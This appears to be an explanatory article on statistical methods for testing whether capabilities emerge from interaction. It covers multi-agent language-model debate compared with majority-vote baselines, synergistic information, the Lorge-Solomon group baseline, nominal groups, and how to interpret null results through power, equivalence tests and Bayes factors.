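# Testing whether a capability emerges from interaction: null results and baseline explanations

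## What it means for a capability to come from interaction

Researchers say that a capability emerges from interaction when a group of parts can do something that the parts cannot do on their own. The parts may be copies of a language model that discuss a problem, a person and an AI system working together, or components inside a single neural network. Testing such a claim requires comparing the group with a version in which the parts do not interact, and much of the difficulty is in building that version fairly.

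Suppose five copies of a language model take the same exam. Each copy writes an answer, reads the other four answers, and revises its own. The majority answer counts as the group's answer, and the group scores higher than one copy that answers once. Did the discussion cause the improvement?

### Five copies against one

Interaction may explain the improvement, but the group also had more attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) estimates that K agents talking over T rounds make roughly KT calls to the model, so five copies over two rounds get ten calls where the single copy gets one. Extra attempts can help even without communication. If a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 percent of the time, and its errors are independent from one copy to the next, the majority of five copies answering without discussion is right about 68 percent of the time. Copies of the same model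 tend to share mistakes, which shrinks the gain, and voting lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Still, a majority vote without discussion often beats a single answer. Sampling one model several times independently and taking the majority answer is usually called self-consistency.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies to see how much this matters. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single greedy pass (one answer, with the model choosing the most likely next word at each step). In 53 of them, the advantage vanished or reversed when the system was compared with several samples from a single model. The other 70 don't establish that discussion produced the advantage, because some baselines may have used fewer resources than the group. A researcher can credit the discussion only if the group beats a baseline that used at least as many resources,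 and can deny it credit only if a baseline that used no more resources than the group did at least as well.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion about questions that require chaining several facts. They find that a single agent can match or beat a group when both have the same budget of reasoning text, and that uncounted computation explains many of the gains reported for groups better than the group architecture does. They also expect groups to catch up where a single agent makes poor use of a long context.

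Other evidence favors interaction. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports gains over self-consistency on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. At comparable compute, debate gained 1.3 percentage points, and mixture-of-agents, where later models read and merge earlier answers, gained 2.7. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran debate on the same exam at equal token counts and found it 1.5 points behind. So even with matched budgets, studies disagree about whether debate helps or hurts.

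When a group of agents outperforms a single query, the larger computation budget is only one possible explanation. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) list the collaboration itself, the protocol that coordinates the agents, the prompt engineering for their roles, and the added computation. They conclude that outperforming a single query does not by itself establish collective intelligence.

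### Baselines, null models and null results

A property or capability of a whole emerges from interaction if its parts, taken separately and then pooled, do not account for it. The definition includes pooling because five copies that never communicate can still vote, and whatever the vote achieves does not come from interaction. A baseline explanation is a simpler account of the same result that requires no interaction. In the exam, the baseline explanation is extra samples. In other cases, it may be memorised training data or a bias that all the parts share.

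Testing a baseline explanation requires a null model, an explicit model of what the data would look like without interaction. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes a language model system as non-communicating if no chain of calls reads another chain's output and a fixed rule, such as a vote, combines the answers. In the exam example, such a null model keeps the questions, the model and the vote, lets the researcher match the number of attempts, and stops the chains from reading each other's output. If it removed the vote as well, it would be too weak, and the group could beat it for reasons unrelated to communication. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, therefore ask anyone who claims emergence to report what the null model preserves and what it destroys.

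A null result occurs when a test does not show the effect it was designed to detect. If the discussing copies score no better than the voting copies, that is a null result for discussion. Discussion may add nothing, or the exam may have had too few questions to reveal a small gain. The test may also have measured the wrong thing, which a longer exam would not fix.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

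AI researchers use "emergent" for at least three things, and only one of them is about interaction.

The interaction sense of emergence is the oldest. The physicist Philip Anderson wrote in 1972 that in large aggregates of particles "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) presents his definition alongside a later one, in which useful computation can arise as a collective property of many simple, equivalent neurons. Flocking is a standard example. Each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, lines up with them and stays close, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles.

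Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a demanding standard for emergence in this sense. They require a new, compressed description of the whole that still predicts its behaviour, and an account of the local mechanism beneath it. For flocks and the other textbook cases they list, they deny that large-scale behaviour alone could justify a claim of emergence. An exam score measures only large-scale behaviour, so by this standard it cannot establish emergence on its own.

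The second sense concerns model size. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This definition compares separate models rather than a whole with its own parts. Much of the later dispute has been about whether the jumps in performance are real or come from how researchers score the answers.

In the third sense, "emergent" means little more than unprogrammed or surprising. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, count four uses of "emergent properties" in language-model research, two of which conflict. Some researchers mean a property that a model has although nobody explicitly trained it for that, while others mean a property that the model learned from its training data, which could simply be called "learned". Rogers and Luccioni give the example of a chatbot that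 produces plausible chess moves, which may surprise its developers even though the web is full of chess transcripts. They call the claim that a property is emergent "only a hypothesis" if it means that the training data held no basis for the property, because nobody has a method for checking the data closely enough.

A capability can be emergent in one of these senses but not in another. An engineer can design a circuit whose output depends jointly on two inputs, and nobody will be surprised by it. A single model can surprise its developers without interacting with any other agent. The fact that an ability appears only in large models does not show whether it depends on parts working together inside them. Evidence for emergence in one sense therefore needs a further argument before it counts as evidence for another.

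### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Information theory can make "more than the sum of the parts" exact. In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) ask how two parts contribute to what one can know about an outcome.

Information about an outcome is unique if one part of a system carries it and the other does not, as when the first part is an exact copy of the outcome and the second is a constant. Information is redundant if several parts each carry it. If both parts are copies of the outcome, for example, the second adds nothing to the first. Information is synergistic if the parts carry it jointly and no part carries it alone. Under Riedl and Rosas's criterion, a system is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters to the task.

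The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or function, XOR. Two fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, have four equally likely combinations. The XOR of the two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| First bit | Second bit | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The XOR of two independent fair bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so determining it takes one bit of information. Knowing that the first bit is 0 leaves two equally likely cases, one with XOR 0 and one with XOR 1. The same is true if the first bit is 1. The first bit alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the XOR, and by symmetry so does the second. Together they determine the XOR, so jointly they carry the full 1 bit.

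A researcher who tests the bits one at a time will find no effect, because each bit has zero correlation with the outcome. The two correlations also sum to zero, and a million more coin tosses would not change this. The null result is correct about each bit, but it is no evidence about the two bits together, which completely determine the outcome.

Testing pairs of inputs rather than single inputs can still miss an interaction. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that when an outcome is the XOR of three fair bits, the three together carry 1 bit of information about it, but no pair carries any.

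XOR is an extreme case, and most functions are mixed. For AND, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, Riedl and Rosas report that the two inputs together carry 0.81 bits of information about the output. Each input alone carries about 0.31 bits. Testing the inputs separately would therefore find some of the information, but the two results would add up to about 0.19 bits less than the joint figure.

Two agents each receive one random bit and must report the XOR of the two bits. Without communicating, neither agent can do better than chance, and neither can a vote over their answers. If one agent sends its bit to the other, the second agent can answer correctly every time, so in this set-up the capability comes from the exchange.

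Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion cannot add information about the answer when every agent receives the same prompt, as the five copies did. Each message is made from the prompt and random noise, so it cannot contain more information about the answer than the prompt does. The proof assumes an ideal reader, though. A real model may benefit from going over a problem again, in conversation or in private, and whether conversation is the better use of computation is an empirical question. Same-prompt debate could still beat a vote by using computation well, but not by pooling evidence, because the agents all have the same evidence.

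Synergy alone can't show that a capability came from interaction, because it describes how an outcome depends on the parts but not what process brought them together. A single agent that holds both bits also gets the XOR right, without any interaction. Riedl and Rosas point out more generally that complex joint behaviour need not come from an equally complex joint mechanism, and they want any causal claim to be supported by ablations (removing a part to see what breaks) or randomised experiments.

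### Taking a claim apart

A claim that a capability came from interaction has four elements. Published work often leaves at least one of them implicit, most often the last.

| Element | What it states | In the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which capability of which whole goes beyond its parts | Five copies answer better because they discuss |
| Baseline | The simpler account that needs no interaction | Five copies get more attempts than one |
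| Test | The comparison on which the two accounts differ | Discussion against a silent vote at equal cost |
| Assumptions | What must hold for the test to bear on the claim | Costs are truly equal; the exam is long enough to show a gain worth having; the silent copies have the same prompts and models |

The assumptions in the last row matter more than their position suggests. Mixture-of-agents can draw on several different models, and a silent vote by copies of one model is then the wrong baseline, because variety among the models could produce the gain even if none of them read the others' answers. The choice of parts is also an assumption. Inside a language model, a "part" might be a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between words) or a whole layer, and Riedl and Rosas stress that theory does not determine which to use. It also does not determine which outcome to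 measure or over what time span. A verdict reached for attention heads over one step may therefore not hold for other parts or longer time spans.

Some researchers treat emergence as a hypothesis that could fail. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) holds that a collective pattern does not identify the rule that produced it, and looks to interventions for evidence. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) accepts a result only if it survives changes to incidental details of the set-up. Other researchers take emergence as given and ask what follows from it. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) give a definition of a valid agent society that requires collective behaviour irreducible to the parts, so they can go on to ask which behaviours are worth studying and how a platform should govern them.

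## What a null result needs before it supports the baseline

In 1932, Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to a social psychology class. Half the students worked in groups of four and half worked alone. The groups solved a much larger share of the puzzles, which Shaw attributed to their interaction. According to Hoppe (1962), in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, she thought that groups rejected wrong answers more efficiently.

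Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, reexamined Marjorie Shaw's figures and offered a simpler explanation. Four people are more likely than one to include somebody who can solve the puzzle, even if they don't help each other think.

### The Lorge-Solomon baseline

Let p be the probability that a person working alone solves a puzzle. That person fails with probability 1 − p, and n people working independently all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

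P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Under the Lorge-Solomon model, this is also the probability that a group of n succeeds. A group solves the puzzle if any member would have solved it alone, and fails otherwise.

The model assumes that a member who finds the answer always carries the group. That is plausible for "eureka" problems, where people recognise the right answer once they see it, but in other tasks a solver might fail to persuade the rest. A group that matches the prediction may therefore have needed some conversation to get the answer accepted. What the model rules out is that conversation produced answers nobody would have found alone. (Where nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, a majority vote like the one among model samples is the more natural baseline.)

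Shaw tested five groups and 21 individuals on three puzzles. Two were river crossings, one with jealous husbands and their wives and the other with missionaries and cannibals. The third was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Lorge and Solomon took the individual success rate on each puzzle as p, set n to 4, and compared the prediction with the groups' results.

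| Puzzle | Solved alone | Solved by groups | Predicted for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

The baseline's predictions are close to the data for the husbands and discs puzzles. If the baseline were true, chance alone would produce a larger gap than the observed one with probability 0.38 for the husbands and 0.43 for the discs, and Lorge and Solomon accepted the model as tenable for both. For the missionaries puzzle the probability was 0.029, and they rejected the model.

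"Tenable" is a weak verdict here, because the groups did better than predicted on all three puzzles and there were only five groups. Even if the predicted success rate of 46 percent is treated as exact, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level could reject it only if all five groups solved the puzzle. If discussion had raised the true success rate to 80 percent, all five would have solved it only about a third of the time. A test on Shaw's data could therefore easily have missed a very large benefit from talking.

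Shaw pooled the three puzzles, which gives 8 successes in 15 attempts for groups and 5 in 63 for individuals. The baseline then predicts about 28 percent for groups, against an observed 53 percent, and Lorge and Solomon's test rejects it. But the same five groups made all 15 attempts. Two of them solved every puzzle and two solved none, so the attempts provide much less information than 15 separate groups would. This dependence makes the group average noisier than the test assumes, so the test is too likely to reject the baseline, although Lorge and Solomon thought the dependence made it conservative. They also acknowledged that groups may carry over more from one puzzle to the next than individuals do, which would be a benefit of working together that the formula leaves out.

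### Nominal groups

A researcher can also use people who work alone as the baseline. Once they finish, the researcher randomly assigns them to "nominal groups", whose members never meet. A nominal group counts as having solved the problem if any member solved it. Nominal groups have the same number of people as interacting groups and the same variety among them, and differ only in that their members have no contact.

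As Hoppe recounts, Marquart used this method on Shaw's problems in 1955 and found no significant difference between real and nominal groups. In 1959, Faust found that real groups solved more anagrams than nominal groups but had no significant advantage on spatial puzzles. When he repeated the experiment, neither difference was significant.

Nominal groups became best known through research on brainstorming. The advertising executive Alex Osborn had claimed that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block tested this with twelve real groups of four men and forty-eight men who worked alone, whom they then sorted at random into twelve nominal groups. They counted an idea once however many members had suggested it. The real groups produced more ideas than single individuals, but Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming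 Groups*, report that the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. Whether working in a group appeared to help therefore depended on the baseline.

Of 22 such experiments in Diehl and Stroebe's review, 18 favoured the nominal groups. The other four, all of which used groups of two, found no difference. Interaction clearly harmed brainstorming. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why, and traced most of the loss to production blocking. Only one person can speak at a time, and the others may forget or suppress ideas while they wait.

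A one-sided test can miss an effect in the opposite direction. Lorge and Solomon tested only whether groups beat the prediction, because they did not expect an unable majority to stop an able minority. This gave their test more power to detect a benefit, but the same test applied to brainstorming would have returned a null result and missed an effect that nearly halved output.

Real groups can also beat a baseline of this kind. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), participants had to work out how ten letters mapped to ten numbers by proposing equations and getting feedback. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. Scientific American reports that the sample was 760 students and that pairs did no better than two people working separately. Without studies like this one, a null result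 against a nominal group would be less informative, because one might suspect that no group could beat the baseline.

### Twenty groups or two thousand

A simple example helps show how much a match with the baseline is worth. If a person alone solves a puzzle with probability 0.2, the baseline predicts that a group of four will solve it with probability 1 − 0.8^4, or about 0.59. Suppose a researcher runs 20 such groups and 12 succeed, a rate of 0.60.

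The observed success rate of 0.60 is close to the baseline's 0.59, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. Discussion could be raising the success rate from 0.59 to 0.75, which most people would call a large gain, or it could be lowering it substantially. If 1,200 of 2,000 groups succeed, the observed rate is still 0.60, but the interval narrows to about 0.58 to 0.62. Researchers commonly express the difference between these two null results in three ways.

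Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. With 20 groups, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects the baseline only if at least 16 succeed. If discussion had raised the true rate by 11 percentage points, to 0.70, the test would detect the gain only about 24 percent of the time. The customary 80 percent power for this gain requires about 120 groups, and with 2,000 the test would almost never miss it.

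Low power is common in AI evaluation, though some recent papers report it. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) studies whether one language model defers to another, with 50 trials per condition. That gives 80 percent power only for medium-to-large effects, roughly a rise in deference from 50 to 74 percent, so the paper interprets its null results cautiously. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) looks back at studies that asked a model each question about brands five times. With a standard rank-based test, five runs give only 15 to 19 percent power to detect even a large difference on a single question. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.85 to +0.70. The paper rightly calls this inconclusive rather than evidence against the effect, since the interval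 is so wide.

High power alone doesn't establish that an effect is negligible, but an equivalence test can show that the effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose a researcher decides that a difference of less than 0.05 from the baseline of 0.59 would not matter, so the true rate must lie between 0.54 and 0.64. She tests whether the data rule out a rate of 0.54 or lower, and separately whether they rule out a rate of 0.64 or higher. If both one-sided tests succeed at the 5 percent level, she can claim equivalence within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies between 0.54 and 0.64. With 20 groups the interval is about 0.42 to 0.76, which is too wide. With 2,000 groups it is about 0.58 to 0.62, which is narrow enough to support the claim.

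A difference can be real and still be too small to matter by the standard that the researchers set, so the two kinds of test can find both a difference and equivalence in the same data. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 percentage points and found performance in the two languages equivalent for the 12 models it could assess. Four of those models also showed a statistically significant difference between the languages, of at most 4.8 points.

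The conclusion then depends heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of routing text through a network made of many specialised sub-networks. At a margin of 0.02 in the training loss, 5 of 10 pairs of designs are equivalent, and at 0.03 all 10 are. A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing such results can therefore choose the conclusion. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and found that none came with a numerical margin declared in advance. Singh does not call any of the claims false, but readers have no declared standard to check them against.

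*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one, so readers can apply their own. The paper also notes that with more than eleven thousand paired trials, an ordinary significance test would flag effects too small to matter. Such a test is therefore a poor way to show that there is no important effect, since it can miss large effects in small studies and detect trivial ones in huge studies.

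Equivalence tests can also be underpowered. In a planning calculation from *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of preregistered studies, a margin-based test would have a 0.52 probability of success if the true effect were exactly zero, or 0.19 after correction for multiple testing. A failed equivalence test is therefore no evidence that an effect exists, because the test can fail even when there is none.

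A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The probability of exactly 12 successes in 20 groups is about 0.179 if the true rate is 0.59, and about 0.114 if it is 0.70. The 20 groups therefore favour the baseline over that alternative by about 1.6 to 1. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the experiment should raise the baseline's probability only from 50 to 61 percent. With 1,200 successes in 2,000 groups, the ratio exceeds 10^19.

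But the Bayes factor depends heavily on the alternative. Against a rate of 0.90, the same 20 groups favour the baseline by about 500 to 1, but this is only evidence that discussion doesn't have a very large effect. Against 0.61, even the 2,000 groups leave the ratio at about 1. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that "the evidence favours no interaction" unless they know how large an interaction the baseline was compared with.

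### Five assumptions behind the inference

All three methods measure how well the data fit the number 0.59. Whether a good fit supports the explanation behind the number depends on further assumptions:

1. The test could have detected the effect.
2. The researcher specified the baseline before seeing the group data.
3. The baseline's inputs, here the success rate of people working alone, are accurate.
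4. The setting gave interaction a chance to help.
5. The baseline predicts more than the absence of a difference, and the other predictions hold as well.

A power calculation assumes that the measurement works. A positive control tests that assumption by running the same procedure on a case known to contain the effect. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model that trains on its own answers becomes able to solve problems it could hardly ever solve before. As a positive control, they trained the model on answers from a stronger model, which should teach it something new. Of 22 problems that the original model almost never solved, training on the stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11, and three forms of self-training improved 0 to 2. The near-absence of gains from self-training is informative because the same procedure detected gains from the stronger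 model's answers. For the ten problems that the original model never solved, the comparison between the two kinds of training was not significant, and Xu and colleagues call that evidence inconclusive.

A positive control also needs to produce an effect about as large as the one in question, because detecting a large effect doesn't prove that a measurement can detect a small one. The mixture-of-experts study had a good control, a different type of router whose loss differed by 0.033. That difference was close to the margin at which all the designs came out equivalent, and the measurement detected it.

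Xu and colleagues also show why the baseline should come before the data. They examined a popular statistic that counts a problem as newly solvable if the model got it wrong in all 128 attempts before training and right at least once afterwards. When they evaluated an untrained model twice, with no training in between, the statistic counted 7 of 25 problems as newly solvable, rather than the zero one might expect. All seven came from single lucky answers. Requiring two correct answers removed them, but this fitted the rule to one sample of noise. Across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the stricter rule had a false-alarm rate of 5.8 percent.

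When the individual success rate is near 0.20, an error in estimating it roughly doubles in the Lorge-Solomon prediction for groups of four. If the true rate is 0.15 rather than 0.20, the prediction drops from 0.59 to 0.48, and if it is 0.25, the prediction rises to 0.68. For the husbands and wives, 3 successes among 21 individuals are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05 to 0.35, so the prediction for groups could be anything from 0.18 to 0.82. Running 2,000 groups would not have helped Shaw much without many more people working alone. In the invented example, about 5,600 people would have to work alone for the prediction to be as precise as the result from 2,000 groups.

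Calculating the baseline from an average success rate can make it too high. Suppose individuals solve half of the questions on an exam with probability 0.4 and never solve the other half. Their average is 0.2, which the formula turns into a baseline of 0.59 for groups of four. But groups of four that gained nothing from discussion would solve 87 percent of the easier questions and none of the hard ones, for an average of about 0.44. Using 0.59 as the baseline could therefore hide a substantial benefit of discussion. Lorge and Solomon avoided this problem by treating each puzzle separately. The formula also gives too high a baseline when groups consist of people with similar abilities, which is one reason to form groups at random.

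Whether the setting gave interaction a chance to help is harder to measure. Hoppe describes a 1928 study in which Watson asked people to make as many words as possible from the letters of a longer word. Groups found more words than individuals did, but fewer than the same number of individuals with their lists combined. Anderson suspected that the groups had run out of time, and in 1961 he repeated the experiment with a longer session. The groups then did about as well as the combined individuals, but no better, so the time limit partly explains Watson's result. With language models, a similar problem arises when no agent has anything to tell the others, as when five copies all read the same prompt. A null result on such a task is weak evidence about agents that start out with different information.

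The last assumption matters because opposite effects can cancel. If discussion helps some groups and hinders others equally often, the average matches the baseline even though interaction strongly affects the groups. Hoppe found something similar with a hard logic puzzle called the Doodlebug problem. Groups of three solved it about as often as the Lorge-Solomon model predicted. But he also scored each phase of the work separately, which showed interference that the overall score did not. The groups did worse than predicted in the synthesis phase, where solvers have to combine their insights.

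Singh found a similar pattern when comparing two ways to compress the same language model. Between the two compressed models, 9.1 percent of answers to a set of maths problems changed from right to wrong and 8.5 percent from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, and the models would have looked nearly interchangeable on that measure alone.

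A baseline gains more support when it makes several predictions that could each fail. With an individual rate of 0.2, the Lorge-Solomon model predicts 0.36 for pairs, 0.49 for groups of three, 0.59 for groups of four and 0.83 for groups of eight. Matching all four values by luck would be much harder than matching one. The model also predicts that groups will never solve a puzzle that no individual can solve, and Shaw's results on the missionaries puzzle posed a problem for that prediction.

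### What to blame when a prediction fails

No individual in Shaw's class solved the missionaries puzzle, but three of the five groups did. To predict that no group would succeed, the baseline needed the assumption that the true success rate of individuals was the observed rate of 0 in 21. The groups' success shows that the baseline, the assumption, or both are false, but not which, so it doesn't establish that the groups reached solutions their members couldn't have found alone.

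A hypothesis rarely predicts anything without added assumptions about the instruments, the participants and the conditions. When the prediction fails, the fault may lie in any of those assumptions rather than in the hypothesis. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem.

Lorge and Solomon rejected their model for this puzzle. But when they built a more elaborate version, they attributed the model's failure to its input. They called the observed rate of zero unrealistic and replaced it with 0.20, which they had calculated backwards from the groups' success rate. With that number, even the simple formula predicts 0.59 against the observed 0.60. This match was almost guaranteed, because 0.20 came from the result the formula was supposed to predict.

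The input may be wrong. If individuals solved the puzzle with probability 0.20, 21 failures in a row would happen in about one class in a hundred. At a rate of 0.05, the probability of 21 failures rises to about a third. But the formula then predicts that only 19 percent of groups succeed, and three or more successes in five groups would happen about 5 percent of the time. No single rate fits both the individual and group results well. This is modest evidence against the baseline, given that there were only five groups.

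The solution is to test the auxiliary assumption separately. Testing another hundred people alone on the missionaries puzzle would have shown whether the individual rate was near zero or near 0.20, without relying on the group results. Anderson did the equivalent for Watson's word game when he tested his objection to the time limit by changing it.

One auxiliary assumption in AI evaluations is that the scoring software extracts answers correctly. Singh rescored one language model's output on a set of maths problems, changing only the filter that extracts the final answer from the text, and measured accuracy went from 23 to 57 percent. If agents that discuss a problem format their answers differently from agents that work alone, a filter like this could create an apparent benefit of discussion or hide a real one. Researchers should read some of the answers before concluding that interaction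 did or did not help.

### A baseline that can fit anything

Researchers can also rescue a baseline too easily by giving it enough freedom to match any result. Lorge and Solomon's more elaborate model comes close to this. They assumed that each puzzle has two stages, and that some people can do both, some only the first, some only the second, and some neither. In this model, a group solves the puzzle if it includes someone who can do the first stage and someone who can do the second, even if no member can do both.

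Lorge and Solomon set the four proportions at 15, 15, 15 and 55 percent for the husbands-and-wives problem. The model then predicts that 61 percent of groups succeed, against the observed 60. For the Tower of Hanoi, they used 10, 10, 10 and 70 percent, and the model predicts 42 percent, against the observed 40. The fit is much closer than with the simple formula. But Shaw's data provide only the share of people who can do both stages. Lorge and Solomon acknowledge that they guessed the other proportions, choosing them to reproduce the groups' success rate.

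With the first proportion held at 15 percent and the rest allowed to vary, the two-stage model can produce any group success rate from about 48 to 93 percent. If four of the five groups had solved the puzzle instead of three, a different set of guesses would have fitted that result too. The close match is therefore almost no evidence for pooled ability. Lorge and Solomon used only proportions they considered psychologically reasonable, and they point out that some unreasonable ones, such as 30 percent for each single-stage group, fit badly because they predict a 92 percent success rate. This restriction does constrain the model, but only loosely, because it rests on their judgement of what is reasonable.

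The two-stage model also stretches "no interaction" to include cases where information passes between members. If one member finds the first step and another builds on it, the group has a capability that no vote over separate final answers would give it. Lorge and Solomon count this as a pooling of abilities. Whether it is emergent by the definition used so far depends on what one pools. Whole answers collected from separate people would not account for the group's success, but separately measured skills at each stage might.

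They proposed a way to replace the guesses with measurements. Everyone first attempts the puzzle alone. The researcher records who completes the first stage, then gives those who failed it the solution to that stage and lets them try the rest. This measures all four proportions from people working alone, so the researcher can predict how groups will do without adjusting any parameters.

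## Debating language models compared with independent votes

In multi-agent debate, the procedure from the exam example, copies of a language model first answer alone. Software then pastes the other copies' answers and reasoning into each copy's prompt, with a request for an updated answer. This step can repeat for several rounds before the vote.

Du, Li and colleagues proposed this procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) and claimed that it improves reasoning and factual accuracy. They ran three copies of an early ChatGPT model for two rounds. On a hundred arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67 percent right, a majority vote of three agents got 69 percent, and the debate got 82 percent. On a hundred problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, the scores were 77, 81 and 85 percent.

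Du and colleagues also describe problems on which every agent began with a wrong answer and the debate still ended on the right one. A vote over the first answers could not have produced the right answer, so these cases bear more directly on emergence than the averages do. But the agents also got a second attempt, which can succeed without help from other agents. Du and colleagues tested a single agent that criticises and revises its own answer, which scored 72 percent on arithmetic and 75 percent on GSM8K, but they did not test a vote among several such agents, which would have included the second attempts without the conversation.

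Their vote also used only three calls to the model, while a debate among three agents over two rounds makes at least six. They left the vote out of their three factual tasks because free-form answers are hard to compare. This reason is fair for biographies, but one of the three tasks was a multiple-choice exam, where votes are easy to count.

### The vote inside the debate

When five agents debate, the answers they give before reading each other's can be counted as a vote of five. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared the majority of these first answers with the majority after further rounds. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on seven question sets, giving 14 pairs of model and question set.

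In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's average over the 14 pairs, a single run got 67.0 percent right, the vote of five got 74.7 percent, and debate got 71.5 percent after two rounds of revision. Debate appears to gain 4.5 points over a single run, but it scores about 3 points lower than the vote.

The vote needed 5 calls and the debate 15. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's directional rule, a baseline with fewer calls than the debate can rule out a gain from interaction but can't establish one. If the debate fails to beat the vote, there is no gain, because agents voting independently with 15 calls could do at least as well as the vote by leaving ten unused. A debate that beats the vote might still lose to those agents if they used all 15.

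Debate trailed the vote in seven of the 14 pairs, tied in one and led in six. Its leads ranged from one to eight questions, on sets of 126 to 300. Even larger leads would not settle the comparison under the rule, because the vote used a third as many calls as debate.

Almost all of debate's average deficit comes from the four pairs that involve arithmetic or GSM8K. With Qwen on arithmetic, the vote scored 99 percent and the debate 76. Over the other ten pairs, debate and vote differ on average by less than a tenth of a point. The data suggest that two more rounds of debate changed very little for most of these tasks, and the claim that debate does harm depends on the maths results.

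Maths answers are the most exposed to scoring errors, because a program has to find a number, rather than a letter, in free text. Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, and on GSM8K a vote among Qwen agents then beat debate by 94.0 to 88.7 percent. When they scored the same comparison with the extraction method of Du and colleagues, debate won by 75.3 to 67.0 percent. They attribute the reversal to the older method marking many correct answers as wrong. If debate also leads agents to write answers that a program can read more easily, part of the gains reported earlier for debate came from formatting.

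Bigger models didn't change the result much. With five copies of Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3 percent on GSM8K and the debate scored 94.0. With three GPT-4 agents on four question sets, the vote and the debate differed by at most about 1.5 points.

### An urn model of debate

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect no gain. An agent's belief can be pictured as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. It then hears the group's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.

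Suppose the urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly with probability 0.6. Five such agents give three right answers on average. Adding three right and two wrong balls makes six right balls out of ten, which is again 0.6. In a lucky round with four right answers the belief rises to 0.7, and in an unlucky one with two it falls to 0.5, but the expected belief stays where it was. In general, if the urn holds A balls, a fraction p of them right, and the agent hears n answers, the expected new fraction is

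(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p

Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief is a martingale if it equals the average belief of the agents it hears. This means that the expected value of the belief after the next round of debate equals its current value. Identical copies that all read each other meet the condition, but copies arranged in a ring that read only their neighbours may not.

The result applies to the average agent's accuracy, but the accuracy of the final vote can still change. In the example, the majority of five first answers is right 68.3 percent of the time. After one round, each agent is still right with probability 0.6, but the same first-round answers have influenced all five, and a new majority vote is right only 66.7 percent of the time. If the urn model is correct, talking makes agents more alike without making them more accurate, which reduces the differences that a majority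 vote relies on.

In the urn model, however, an agent adds one ball for an answer, whether the answer has a sound proof or is a guess. The model assumes that agents can't tell the two apart, whereas supporters of debate think they can. The theorem is therefore a null model of what debate would do if only the number of supporters mattered. It doesn't show whether real agents behave that way.

Choi and colleagues checked this by tracking the agents' average accuracy from round to round, and they describe the curves as essentially flat. For Qwen on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, accuracy goes from 79.0 percent in round 1 to 78.7 in round 5, but on formal logic it falls from 49 to 40. The curves begin at round 1, when the five agents average 54 percent on arithmetic, while a single agent answering alone scores 81. If round 1 is the first exchange, as the paper's numbering implies, the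 exchange itself lowered average accuracy by 27 points, which a martingale doesn't predict. Formatting may again explain some of the drop.

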